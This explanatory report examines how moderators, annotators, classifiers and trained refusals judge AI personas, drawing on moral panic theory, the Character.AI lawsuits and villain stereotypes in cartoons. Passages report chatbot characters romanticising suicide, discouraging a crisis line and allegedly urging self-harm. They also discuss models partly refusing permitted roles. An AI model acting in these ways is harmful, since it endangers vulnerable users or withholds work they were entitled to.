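# Cultural bias in judging which AI personas count as dangerous

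## How an AI persona comes to be judged dangerous

A large language model writes by predicting what text comes next, and with suitable instructions it can write as almost anyone. An AI persona is a character, role or identity that someone instructs or trains such a model to speak as. The most familiar is the helpful assistant that a chatbot presents by default, but chatbots also speak as pirates, therapists, dead poets and demons. Moderators, annotators, regulators and other language models decide which personas are harmful enough to refuse, filter, label or remove. There is mostly indirect evidence on whether these decisions reflect the norms of the culture that makes them, and on whether the resulting restrictions fall unfairly on some identities.

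Personas are most numerous on character platforms. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025), a safety study of 16 such platforms, describes sites where users create characters and list them publicly for others to chat with. A single platform can hold hundreds of thousands of characters, and JanitorAI, one of the largest, drew about 103 million visits a month. Companion apps such as Replika typically offer a user one persona and build a long relationship between the two. In games such as AI Dungeon, players publish scenarios for other players. Anyone can also type a role into a general chatbot. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 23,000 comments on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and found users telling the chatbot DeepSeek to act as a "top-tier" master of Bazi, a system that reads a person's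 fate from the time of birth.

Researchers also use "persona" to mean little more than an identity. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a demographic persona by the typical traits of a group, such as an occupation, a hobby or a personality type. Such a persona may have no name or story.

Suppose a user creates a fortune-teller persona that reads palms, passes on messages from dead relatives and gives advice about marriages and jobs. How strange this looks depends on where the person judging it lives. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025), a survey of 35 countries, found that 79% of South Africans believe the spirits of ancestors can help or harm them, compared with 36% of Americans and 20% of Swedes. It also found that 47% of South Africans and 45% of Indians consult a fortune-teller, a horoscope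 or something similar to see the future, compared with 9% of Americans and 4% of Greeks.

The survey figures are a reason to expect judgments to differ, but they do not show that South Africans will find the persona harmless and Swedes will not. Belief in magic can also make a persona seem more dangerous. In Ghana, 87% of adults think spells, curses or other magic can influence people's lives, and they may see a chatbot that offers to lay a curse as a real threat, while a sceptic may see only a performance.

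### From norm to restriction

A judgment about the fortune-teller can take effect at several points, most visibly in a written rule. JanitorAI's *Hate And Discrimination* guideline (2026) confines "real, current deities and religious figures" from sacred texts to platonic settings, but allows "past" figures such as the Egyptian gods in romantic or sexual ones. If the fortune-teller channels a goddess, a moderator therefore has to decide whether the goddess's religion is still current. Read literally, the reference to sacred texts also leaves out spirits that people know only from oral tradition, so the rule protects some living religions better than others.

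Other rules apply to a persona because of what it does. Character.AI bars users from seeking or providing medical, legal, financial or tax advice, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. A fortune-teller persona that tells a user when to sell a house comes close to breaking this rule. On AI Dungeon, creators rate the content they publish, with a suggestion from an AI tool, and moderators settle unclear cases according to the safety expectations of "the broader player community". That standard is openly a norm, and what it allows depends on who the players are.

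In China, the state writes some of the rules. Li and colleagues recount how Republican reformers and later socialist campaigns branded divination "feudal superstition". Platforms still often flag explicit terms such as "fortune telling", so users write *Xuanxue*, the name of an old metaphysical school, instead. Yet some forms of divination have regained partial standing as traditional culture. In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China consulted on draft rules for human-like AI (*国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*). The draft barred content that carries on "illegal religious activities", but it also required training data to fit "core socialist values" and reflect fine traditional Chinese culture. It barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users, which could apply to a medium persona that speaks as a widow's late husband. The final measures followed in 2026,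 according to the legal survey *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026).

Rules take effect through an annotator, a person or model that assigns labels such as "villain" or "harmful". Wei and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's traits from a fixed list. The annotator must pick one occupation, but the list has no entry for a fortune-teller. The closest entries include "Mythical Creature", "Villain or Dark Character" and "Mixed or Story Character". To a South African user the persona may resemble a neighbour, but most of these entries would label it as fantasy. A norm can enter at this stage without anyone intending it, because whoever drew up the list did not think of fortune-telling.

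Moderators' labels can be even looser. JanitorAI's *Content Guidelines Glossary* (2026) warns that moderators may remove a fantastical creature that resembles a real animal under "Bestiality", and a character with contradictory age details under "Minor Content", even if the only problem is the inconsistency. The platform adds that its labels "are not subject to semantic dispute". A count of removals under a label therefore reflects how moderators classified the characters, which may be a poor guide to what the characters did.

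Labels then become training data for classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. Wei and colleagues built one that uses a character's labelled traits, including occupation, gender, body type and personality, to predict whether it will give unusually many unsafe answers. The classifier therefore predicts behaviour in large part from identity. They propose using it for warnings, search filters and advice to creators. A platform that used it would warn users about a new fortune-teller before the character had spoken to anyone, because it resembled earlier characters.

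The model itself may also decline a role, fully or partly. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels for this: the model takes on the role fully, shows some of the role while still identifying as an AI, or does not take it on at all. A chatbot that answers "I'm an AI and can't reach the dead, but here is what a medium might tell you" falls in the middle. The user does not get the fortune-teller, even though no moderator has removed anything.

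The refusal comes from training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic process in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. Finally, they adjust the first model so that it produces answers with high scores. If the raters tend to prefer a chatbot that politely disowns the spirits, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give them. Companies also write down the behaviour they want; OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls that document the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But a preference learned from raters need not appear in any document. The default assistant persona may also lean away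 from the spiritual. Lu and colleagues took models that had not yet had assistant training and pushed them towards the assistant persona, and the models then described their purpose in religious or spiritual terms much less often.

A persona can run into any of these obstacles without meeting the others. Outsiders can contest a written rule more easily than a tendency in a reward model, because only the rule can be read. A user who meets a chatbot that seems reluctant to play a persona may never learn that the reluctance came from a judgment about that persona.

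### Identity, role and conduct

An AI persona may be labeled "dangerous" because of its identity, its role in a story, or its conduct. Identity is what the character is, such as a medium, a woman, or a follower of a traditional religion. Role is the part the character plays in the story, such as the villain. Conduct is what the persona does to the person using it. If a fortune-teller persona tells a frightened user that their family is cursed and that only a payment will lift the curse, that is harmful conduct, and it would be just as harmful coming from a bank manager persona.

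A character can be harmful within a story without being harmful to the user, and the reverse is also true. A fortune-teller may poison the king in the story and still treat the user courteously, while a kindly fortune-teller heroine may advise the user to stop taking insulin. JanitorAI draws this distinction for crime by allowing characters to commit clearly fictional crimes but prohibiting content that encourages real ones. The platform also restricts some identities, which is not always sinister. For example, it prohibits historic groups based on racial hatred, such as the Ku Klux Klan.

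Labelling schemes often blur the distinction. Wei and colleagues classify "Villain or Dark Character" as an occupation, in the same group as soldiers, bodyguards and superheroes. Each character gets only one occupation, so a nurse who is the villain of her story can be labelled as a nurse or as a villain, but not both.

Still, identity and conduct are linked in a language model, because the model infers how to behave from the character it is playing. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the default assistant in the model's internal representations, but that the demon gives harmful answers more often. Distance from the assistant is therefore a poor test of danger. A judge who is warier of demons than of angels is not merely prejudiced, since the demon identity does help predict conduct. Identities like the fortune-teller's are harder cases, because a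 judge may assume a link to bad conduct that nobody has measured.

### Two claims

The suspicion of cultural bias contains two claims. The first is that labels vary with the judge's culture, so annotators in Stockholm and Durban will differ systematically about whether the same persona is harmful. The second is that some identities are restricted more than their conduct warrants.

Annotators in different places can disagree about which personas are harmful without the platform treating any identity worse overall. Suppose the Stockholm annotators mark the fortune-teller as harmful and the Durban annotators do not. If the platform acts only on evidence that a persona has threatened or cheated users, the disagreement doesn't affect which personas it restricts. If the platform does use the labels, annotators in each place may be strict about different characters, so the effects may balance out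 across identities. One group may also be right. The platform's fortune-tellers may in fact frighten users into paying, and annotators who have seen the trick before may spot it sooner.

The second claim can also be true without the first. If every culture shares a prejudice against some group, annotators everywhere will agree, and their agreement will make the unfair label look reliable. To establish the second claim, a study needs a measure of conduct that is independent of the disputed label.

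### Measuring agreement

An agreement score is a number for how often annotators give the same label. The simplest is the raw percentage, and it flatters annotators when one label is common. Suppose two people each judge the same 100 personas. They agree that 10 are harmful and that 70 are acceptable, and on the other 20 they split, ten each way. Raw agreement is 80%. But each marked 20 personas harmful, so if both had handed out their labels at random they would still have agreed on 68% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

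kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the study by Li and colleagues, two human coders reached a kappa above 0.90 when they sorted comments about divination. When the team added a language model as a further coder, they reported a kappa only above 0.60, using Fleiss's version, which allows for more than two annotators. Wei and colleagues report 91.2% agreement for their trait labels, but this is a raw percentage, not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with either kappa. It also overstates agreement because they compared Gemini with the majority vote of three models, one of which was Gemini.

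This form of kappa suits tasks where each annotator gives an item one label. When annotators may choose several, researchers can use the Jaccard score, which divides the number of labels the annotators share by the number that at least one of them used. If one annotator calls the fortune-teller "mystical, charming, deceitful" and another chooses "mystical, charming, compassionate", they share two of four labels, so the score is 0.5. The ordinary Jaccard score does not correct for chance agreement.

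Researchers usually analyse ratings on a scale, such as danger from 1 to 7, with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of all the variation in ratings that lies between groups. Suppose people in many countries rate the fortune-teller, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.3 between countries and 2.7 among people within the same country. The intraclass correlation is 0.3 / (0.3 + 2.7), or 0.10, so country accounts for a tenth of the variation, and two neighbours may easily disagree more than two national averages do. Researchers also compute the statistic with the personas as the groups. A high value then means that raters agree about each persona, which is nearly the opposite of a cultural divide, so readers have to check what the groups are.

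### Measuring error

These scores don't measure whether a label is correct, so researchers also compare a system's decisions with labels they take to be true. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the system wrongly flags. If 200 personas are acceptable and a filter flags 20 of them, the rate is 10%. Wei and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model in place of a human annotator, to mark answers as safe or unsafe, and checked it against 500 answers they had labelled themselves. Their accuracy figures imply that it flagged 42 of the 224 answers they considered safe, a false positive rate of about 19%. Another judge, Qwen3Guard, scored slightly better on their overall measure even though it flagged more of those 224 answers, about 58, or 26%.

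How often a system flags each group is weak evidence of bias on its own, because one group may contain more harmful personas. Suppose that 40 of 100 fortune-teller personas and 10 of 100 career coaches press users for money. A filter that catches every harmful persona and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 46 fortune-tellers and 19 coaches, even though a harmless persona runs the same risk in either group. Another filter might flag 40 in each group by catching every harmful persona and wrongly flagging 30 coaches. Despite the equal flagging rates, this filter flags a third of the harmless coaches and none of the harmless fortune-tellers.

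Comparing false positive rates is better, but the result depends on who decided which personas were harmful. Suppose that, with the first filter, 25 of the 40 "harmful" fortune-tellers had never asked for money, and the annotators had counted any claim to speak with the dead as harm. Judged by conduct alone, 85 of the fortune-tellers are acceptable, and the filter wrongly flagged 31 of them. Its decisions are the same, but its false positive rate for fortune-tellers rises from 10% to 36%.

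## What the theory of moral panic predicts

Sociologists were debating disputed labels long before chatbots existed. Researchers on crime used to assume that certain acts were deviant and ask why some people committed them. Howard Becker, an American sociologist, asked who had called the acts deviant. In *Outsiders* (1963), he wrote that "social groups create deviance by making the rules whose infraction constitutes deviance". Deviance in this sense means departing from a group's norms, whether or not anyone is harmed.

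Sociologists call this approach labelling theory. Some people campaign for a rule and others enforce it, and Becker called both kinds moral entrepreneurs. The enforcers label particular people as rule-breakers, and those people become outsiders if others accept the label. On a character platform, the policy writer who bars personas from giving medical advice creates a rule, and the moderator who decides that a herbalist persona has broken it enforces it.

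Becker also distinguished breaking a rule from being labeled deviant. Some people break rules without anyone noticing, while others, whom he called the falsely accused, are labeled without having broken any. The falsely accused correspond to a filter's false positives. If deviance were only a label, no label could be wrong, so a study of unfair labels needs a separate measure of conduct.

### From incident to lasting control

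The sociologist Stanley Cohen described how a whole society can come to apply a label at the same time. His *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) examined the public reaction to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, in English seaside towns in the 1960s. The Open University's *Media and moral panics* describes the events themselves as rather banal.

In Cohen's sequence, the mass media first exaggerate an incident and stereotype the people involved. Editors, bishops and politicians then condemn them, acting as what Becker called moral entrepreneurs, while experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The accused become "folk devils", figures onto whom people project worries that may have little to do with the incident. Authorities adopt measures to deal with the perceived threat. The alarm usually fades, but it can leave behind new laws and policies.

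Once a group has become a folk devil, people read its ordinary behaviour differently. Children & Young People Now's *Classic text revisited* recalls Cohen's illustration that observers assume a group of Mods at a bus stop must be waiting for trouble, though they would think anyone else there was probably waiting for a bus. The reaction can also make the original behaviour worse, because attention and policing harden the group or attract recruits. Cohen later conceded that this amplification does not always happen.

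*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) adds that people in a moral panic treat the incident as a symptom of something larger, such as the collapse of family life. Garland also argues that a group becomes a folk devil when its conduct touches on guilt or mixed feelings that onlookers already have. On this account, fear of child abusers draws on parents' guilt about neglecting their own children. This is the most speculative part of the theory. Garland himself cites the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that studies of moral panic often fail to show that the background anxieties exist, let alone that they caused the outcry.

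### The test of disproportion

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later turned Cohen's sequence into a checklist of five features: concern about some conduct, hostility towards those held responsible, broad consensus that the threat is serious, a reaction out of proportion to the threat, and volatility (the alarm erupts suddenly and may die down as fast).

Most of these features would also be present if the alarm were fully deserved. People in a town with a murderer at large will suddenly become concerned, hostile and united. Only disproportion separates a panic from a sensible response, and the rest of the theory depends on it.

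A reaction can be disproportionate even when the threat is real. In *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) accept that methamphetamine is harmful, but ask whether trying it leads to "instant addiction", as many news reports claimed. People can exaggerate the number of victims, the cost, the spread of the problem, or the certainty that a small harm will lead to a large one. They can exaggerate the dangers of AI personas in all of these ways. Someone might accept that some fortune-teller personas cheat users, but doubt that most do, or that a user who asks for a horoscope will end up handing over savings.

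Goode and Ben-Yehuda also point out that people within one society choose different folk devils. American conservatives are more likely to want laws against burning the flag, and liberals are more likely to want laws against hate speech. Each side tends to think the other is overreacting.

### Batman, vampires and the Comics Code

The American campaign against comic books is a useful precedent because the accused were fictional characters. By 1952, Goode and Ben-Yehuda write, about 20 publishers were releasing 650 titles a month, and a third of all comics were horror comics. Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who worked with young offenders, had been arguing since 1948 that comics caused delinquency. As evidence, he described boys who had read horror comics and turned to crime. Such cases can't show that the comics made a difference, because comics were selling at least 80 million copies a week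 and a psychiatrist could have found readers in almost any group of boys, including well-behaved ones.

In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), Wertham read Batman and Robin's life together as a homosexual "dream wish" and Wonder Woman as a lesbian version of Batman. He also thought Superman gave children the idea that they could fly. The charge against Superman concerns an effect on readers, which someone could in principle have checked by looking for children hurt while trying to fly. The other two charges concern the characters' identity, and their force depended on a norm, widely shared in 1954, that homosexuality was itself a danger to the young.

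That year Wertham testified before a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency. Senator Estes Kefauver held up a cover showing a woman's severed head, and its publisher, Bill Gaines of EC Comics, defended it as being in good taste for a horror comic. Publishers then adopted the Comics Code to regulate themselves, as Hollywood had done with the Hays Code. Many distributors refused comics without the Code's seal, and EC went out of business, with only *Mad* magazine surviving. Wertham had opposed legal bans, but the Code was harder to fight than a law in one respect, because nobody could challenge it in court as state censorship.

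The Code restricted sex and violence and forbade criticism of religion. It also banned characters such as vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead, whatever they did in the story. A 1971 revision allowed vampires, ghouls and werewolves again if writers handled them in the tradition of *Dracula*, *Frankenstein* and other respected literature, but it still banned the walking dead. Dracula kills people too, so conduct cannot explain why vampires were readmitted and zombies were not. Dracula came from a novel that the Code listed as respected literature, while the zombie came from Haitian folklore.

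British campaigners won a law against horror comics in 1955. Goode and Ben-Yehuda say that nobody in the campaign produced systematic evidence that the comics caused delinquency or any other behaviour. The comics may still have been harmful, but Parliament acted on a causal claim without testing it, and the argument that the reaction was disproportionate rests on that.

### Objections to the theory

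Disproportion is hard to measure. When Stuart Hall and colleagues described the alarm over street robbery in 1970s England as a moral panic, the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed both their reading of the robbery statistics and their view of how people ought to respond to violent crime. Better statistics could settle only the first dispute. The writer Simon Watney went further, arguing that a sociologist who finds a reaction excessive is only comparing it with their own picture of the world.

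Garland replies that researchers can count robberies, estimate damage and even estimate risks with reasonable objectivity, but that it is largely unavoidable that people will judge differently how bad a given wrong is. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* likewise argues that researchers can examine disproportion and exaggeration empirically. Annotators in Accra and Stockholm might therefore agree on how often a persona that acts as a spirit medium claims to carry messages from the dead, but disagree on whether a false message wrongs a grieving user. A study that reports only their final labels will mix disagreements about what the persona does with disagreements about whether it is wrong.

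A second worry is that people use "moral panic" to dismiss real harm. Cohen said that the term does not imply that the problem is imaginary, but many who adopted it were less careful. Garland writes that criminologists in the 1970s used it to dismiss evidence of rising crime. Jock Young, who may have been the first to use the phrase in print, later helped found a school of criminology based on taking crime seriously. The historian Philip Jenkins set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet but concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

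Goode and Ben-Yehuda's history of the American "sexual psychopath" laws shows how real harm and overreaction can occur together. Between 1937 and 1950, a dozen states and the District of Columbia passed such laws, typically after a few serious sex crimes in quick succession received national publicity. Some of the crimes were horrific, but neither the fear nor the law followed a rise in the number of sex crimes in any state. Garland advises treating the reaction as partly independent of the problem and studying both. He also warns against failing to react to something that deserves a reaction, which Cohen called denial.

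### The alarm over companion chatbots

The alarm over character chatbots began after Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 following months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that other families also sued, accusing the platform of giving their children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, without a court deciding whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

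Senate Democrats opened an inquiry into companion apps in 2025, and Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026. Newly unredacted parts of the Kentucky complaint allege that characters insulted users and encouraged them to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The complaint describes some of the users as children but does not give their ages, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, but the company had added safety measures by then, so the failed attempt is weak evidence about how the characters behaved in 2025.

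Journalists have also observed some of the behaviour directly. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding many characters devoted to suicide soon after Garcia sued. Their profiles often advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but in conversation they romanticised suicide. One, called "Angel to Dead", acted offended when the reporters said they wanted human help, and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line. This account is evidence of how some characters behaved, but not of how common the behaviour was. It also shows the risk of judging personas by identity, since a moderator who removed demons and kept angels and counsellors would have left these characters up.

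There is less evidence on the overall scale of harm. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. They describe many ways companions might harm people, but offer most of the causal links as hypotheses for others to test. They count a user as harmed if that person would be better off without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A chatbot that comforts a lonely teenager on most days but handles a crisis badly could be better than no companion and still cause harm by the second standard. That would be a reason to redesign the chatbot rather than ban it.

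Character.AI responded with pop-ups pointing users to mental health resources, then barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with characters, leaving them one-off stories and videos. On October 12, 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that lists high costs first, along with potential liabilities from litigation and regulators' demands. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that the platform was as dangerous as its accusers say, or that a panic destroyed it. In December the company chose a buyer to keep the platform running, subject to a court hearing on December 7 and 8. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that no under-18s' accounts will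 pass to the buyer.

### How well Cohen's sequence fits

Much of the sequence fits the theory. An incident was followed by heavy press coverage, and public officials took up the cause. The alarm drew on older worries about lonely teenagers and screens. Officials widely agreed with one another. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set conditions on what may happen to users' data in the sale. The block on minors has so far stayed in place, even after the company became insolvent.

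The beginning fits the theory badly, however, because the incident here was a child's death, whereas Cohen studied scuffles that newspapers exaggerated. Nobody has settled whether the coverage exaggerated the danger in this case, because that depends on how many users would have come to harm anyway. It would also be crass to call a bereaved mother a "moral entrepreneur". Garland noticed that several experts on moral panics were similarly reluctant after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and declined to call the reaction a moral panic even though it met most of their criteria.

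The folk devil here also differs from the Mods, who were teenagers with little power to answer back. It is a company with lawyers and a press office, and investors had valued it at a billion dollars. It is also doubtful that the alarm is volatile, since it has lasted more than two years and was still producing news in December 2026.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), Luccioni and LaCroix argue that panic about AI reverses the classic pattern in two ways. The people warning loudest of catastrophe are the executives, scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, whereas Cohen described outsiders condemning a subculture. The target is also an imagined, all-powerful version of a commercial product rather than a marginal group of people. They say the alarm works as advertising, because a technology that could end civilisation must be worth a great deal.

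Their argument is about fears of runaway AI, and it is incomplete even there, since they mention open warning letters signed by thousands of researchers and policymakers. It does not apply well to companion chatbots, because parents, prosecutors and journalists raised that alarm, and Character.AI plainly did not profit from it. Their point that the target of the fear is a product applies better. But a persona can also have the identity of a human group. If a platform removes personas that are mediums or followers of a minority religion, people who share that identity may reasonably feel that the judgment is about them.

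### What to expect of persona labels

If the theory holds for AI personas, annotators should judge personas more strictly after a publicised incident, especially those that resemble the one in the news. Researchers could test this by asking annotators to label a fixed set of personas before and after such an incident is publicised. The personas' conduct would be the same, so any change in the labels would come from the annotators or from what they had read.

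The theory also predicts that annotators will treat personas as Cohen's public treated the Mods at the bus stop, judging the same behavior differently depending on who does it. If a persona tells a user, "Don't mention this to your family yet," the advice may pass as tact from a career coach but look like the start of a fraud from a fortune-teller. An experimenter could give annotators the same transcript under both names and compare the labels. A difference would show that identity affects the judgment, but this need not be prejudice if fortune-tellers do commit more fraud.

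The theory predicts that restrictions will fall hardest on identities that have few defenders. Garland observes that groups with access to the media can now contest the label, so some moral panics turn into open cultural conflicts. Members of a large church can complain to a platform in great numbers, while followers of a small oral tradition may not learn that a rule affects them. The theory also predicts that societies will fear different personas because they start with different anxieties. In China, campaigns against "feudal superstition" made the fortune-teller an obvious candidate, whereas American alarm has centred on companions for teenagers. The theory gives no way to predict which persona a society will pick.

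Finally, the theory predicts that restrictions will outlast the alarm that produced them. The Comics Code still banned zombies 17 years after the Senate hearings. A platform could guard against this by setting a date to review each emergency rule against data on how personas behave, such as how often each kind gives unsafe answers.

None of this would show that a particular restriction is wrong. Garland compares two alarms about children: claims of satanic ritual abuse, which appear to have had no basis, and claims of ordinary child abuse, which were often true. Someone who studied only the outcry could not have told them apart. Suppose that a newspaper reports on a fortune-teller persona that talked a widow out of her savings, politicians demand action, and a platform removes all 100 of its fortune-tellers. These events match Cohen's sequence. If 40 of the 100 were pressing users for money,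 the removal protected people from those 40, but it also took 60 harmless personas away from their users. Whether the removal was justified depends on how much money users were losing and on whether the platform could have removed only the 40.

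## Studies of who is made the villain in fiction

Anyone who judges AI personas has already encountered many fictional villains, and storytellers often mark them by their appearance and speech. Researchers identify these markers through content analysis, in which coders record the same traits, such as accent, appearance and moral role, for every character in a set of films or programmes.

### Accent

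In Disney's cartoon *The Three Little Pigs* (1933), the wolf tries to get into the pigs' house disguised as a Jewish pedlar with a Yiddish accent. Disney replaced the offensive images in 1948 but kept the accent until a later revision. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green discussed this scene at the start of her 1997 study of Disney's films. She and a team of assistants coded 371 speaking characters in 24 animated films, from *Snow White* (1937) to *The Lion King* (1994).

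In *Teaching children to discriminate?*, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, Boyd and Hejná (2024) compared her figures with a new count of 273 characters in 12 Disney films released between 2009 and 2021. The table gives the share of characters in each accent group who were immoral, excluding those whose morality the coders could not determine.

| Accent | Immoral, 1937–1994 | Immoral, 2009–2021 |
|---|---|---|
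| American English | 33 of 166 (20%) | 47 of 169 (28%) |
| British or other native English | 28 of 92 (30%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Foreign accent | 11 of 27 (41%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |

In the older films, 41% of characters with foreign accents were immoral, twice the rate for characters with American accents. Accent was still a poor way to identify villains. A viewer who assumed that every foreign-accented character was a villain would have been wrong about 16 of the 27 and missed 61 of the 72 immoral characters. The 41% figure is also uncertain because it rests on so few characters, some of whom may reflect a single creative decision, as with the two Siamese cats in *Lady and the Tramp*.

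In *The Good, the Bad, and the Foreign*, Dobrow and Gidney (1998) found a similar pattern in children's television cartoons. Trained coders analysed a dozen cartoons and found that villains "consistently used non-American accents". Accounts differ on how many characters the study covered. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues give 222, while a magazine article republished by Pocket gives 323.

In the recent Disney films the pattern has reversed. The only immoral character with a foreign accent is Dang Hu in *Raya and the Last Dragon*. One reason is where the stories take place, as in *Encanto*, which is set in Colombia and gives the heroine's grandmother a Colombian accent. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues also suspect that Disney has become wary of seeming racist, since it now shows warnings about stereotypes before some of its older films. They offer no evidence from inside the company,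 so this is a guess. Standard American English is still favored in some ways, since nine of the 11 protagonists speak it.

If a single studio can reverse its habits in a generation, people's ideas of how a villain sounds may depend on which films they grew up with. Two annotators from the same city, one aged 60 and the other 20, could have learned different cues.

### What children learn from the cartoons

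Counting characters can't show whether audiences absorb the pattern. The psychologists Thomas St. Pierre and Elizabeth Johnson looked for a connection in *Linking the depiction of accents in children's media to the development of language stereotypes*. Utrecht University's *Dr. Tom St Pierre* lists it as a 2026 article in *Child Development*. The researchers first asked seven- and eight-year-olds in the Toronto area what they watched, then analysed 105 of the films and series the children named. According to the University of Toronto's *Why must cartoon villains have an accent?*, the old bias was "still strong, if not stronger".

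The researchers then told children they were helping to choose voice actors for a new cartoon, and asked whether each voice would suit a hero or a villain. The children overwhelmingly judged the non-standard accents to suit villains. Children whose favourite shows had more of this bias also showed more of it. Even children whose parents both spoke with accents made this association, which suggests that hearing an accent at home does not protect a child from the stereotype.

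Johnson calls this the strongest evidence so far that media exposure affects children's attitudes, but it is still a correlation. Parents who hold the stereotype may choose different programmes for their children and also pass it on directly. The university does not report the strength of the correlation, so it is hard to tell how much of a child's bias television could explain.

The Toronto study and the study that found a reversal at Disney looked at different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Children watch films from many studios, including old ones. The categories also differ. The University of Toronto Mississauga's *What happens when cartoon villains have an accent?* uses "foreign" for what the main university's account calls "non-standard", and both give the British voices of Captain Hook and Scar as examples. Lippi-Green would have counted those voices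 as native English. A study that groups British and Slavic accents together can find a strong bias against "foreign" voices even if most of the villains have British accents.

An experiment can come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Who saves the day?*, researchers tested whether briefly watching heroes with foreign accents would weaken children's association between those accents and villainy. They showed 112 children aged seven to nine cartoon clips in which the characters with foreign accents were either heroes or villains. A difference between the two groups would not by itself show that the hero clips weakened the association, because the villain clips might have strengthened it. The University of Toronto describes research on positive portrayals as still in progress, and Johnson says only that they "might" reduce the bias.

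### The Hays Code and queer-coded villains

Researchers can identify a character's accent by listening. Critics have long argued that villains also have traits that audiences associate with gay people, but these traits are harder to count.

The usual explanation for villains with stereotypically queer traits begins with the Hays Code, which Hollywood's studios adopted in 1930 to regulate their own films. It forbade "sex perversion", a term that then covered homosexuality. Film-makers could not present an openly gay character, so they hinted at one through stereotypical voices, clothes and gestures, a practice scholars call queer coding. The Code also required films to keep the audience's sympathy away from wrongdoers. Giving these traits to a sympathetic character might look like approval, so they became concentrated in villains, who could be shown meeting a bad end.

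Most of the familiar examples come from Disney films of the late 1980s and 1990s. The drag queen Divine inspired the look of Ursula, the sea witch in *The Little Mermaid*. Governor Ratcliffe in *Pocahontas* wears pink and has bows in his braided hair, and Scar in *The Lion King* has a languid, theatrical manner. The Hays Code had lapsed two decades before the earliest of these films, so it can't have required any of these choices. If it influenced them, it did so by establishing a type that later animators copied.

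Some of those animators were gay themselves, including Andreas Deja, who worked on Scar and on Jafar, the villain of *Aladdin*. He also worked on Gaston in *Beauty and the Beast*, a villain whose main trait is exaggerated manliness. An artist may enjoy drawing a flamboyant villain without meaning that flamboyance is wicked, but a child sees only the finished character. The animator Rebecca Sugar has said that it is "really heavy" for a child to exist in cartoons only "as a villain or a joke".

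The evidence on queer coding is weaker than the evidence on accent, because much of it comes from examples critics chose. A fair count would also include effeminate heroes and sidekicks, and villains with no such traits. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues consider queer coding too subtle for their method, but they cite the linguists Carmen Fought and Karen Eisenhauer, who find it in two of the recent films, in the characters of Mother Gothel in *Tangled* and Tamatoa, the giant crab in *Moana*. If that reading is right, Disney stopped giving its villains foreign accents but continued to give some of them queer traits. Lippi-Green had criticized the foreign accents in widely cited work, and a studio can check for accents more easily than for queer traits.

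Scar in *The Lion King* has a British accent and an effeminate manner, and he also murders his brother. It is hard to tell which of these leads a viewer to call him evil, though only the murder is a good reason to do so.

### Looks, conduct and moral role

Gehman, Guglielmo and Schwebel (2021), in *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality*, coded both the appearance and the conduct of 138 heroes and 45 villains in 42 of the highest-grossing American children's films since 1948. They recorded traits such as attractiveness and accent, and scored from 1 to 5 how much each character valued care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (purity or sacredness).

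Cohen's d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, and a d of 0.5 is moderate. Attractive characters scored much higher on care and fairness than unattractive ones (d = 1.70), and poor characters scored higher than rich ones (0.86). Characters with American accents scored higher than those with non-American accents, but the gap was smaller (0.48). Weight made no significant difference, although the safety classifier built by Wei and colleagues uses body type as one of the traits for predicting unsafe answers.

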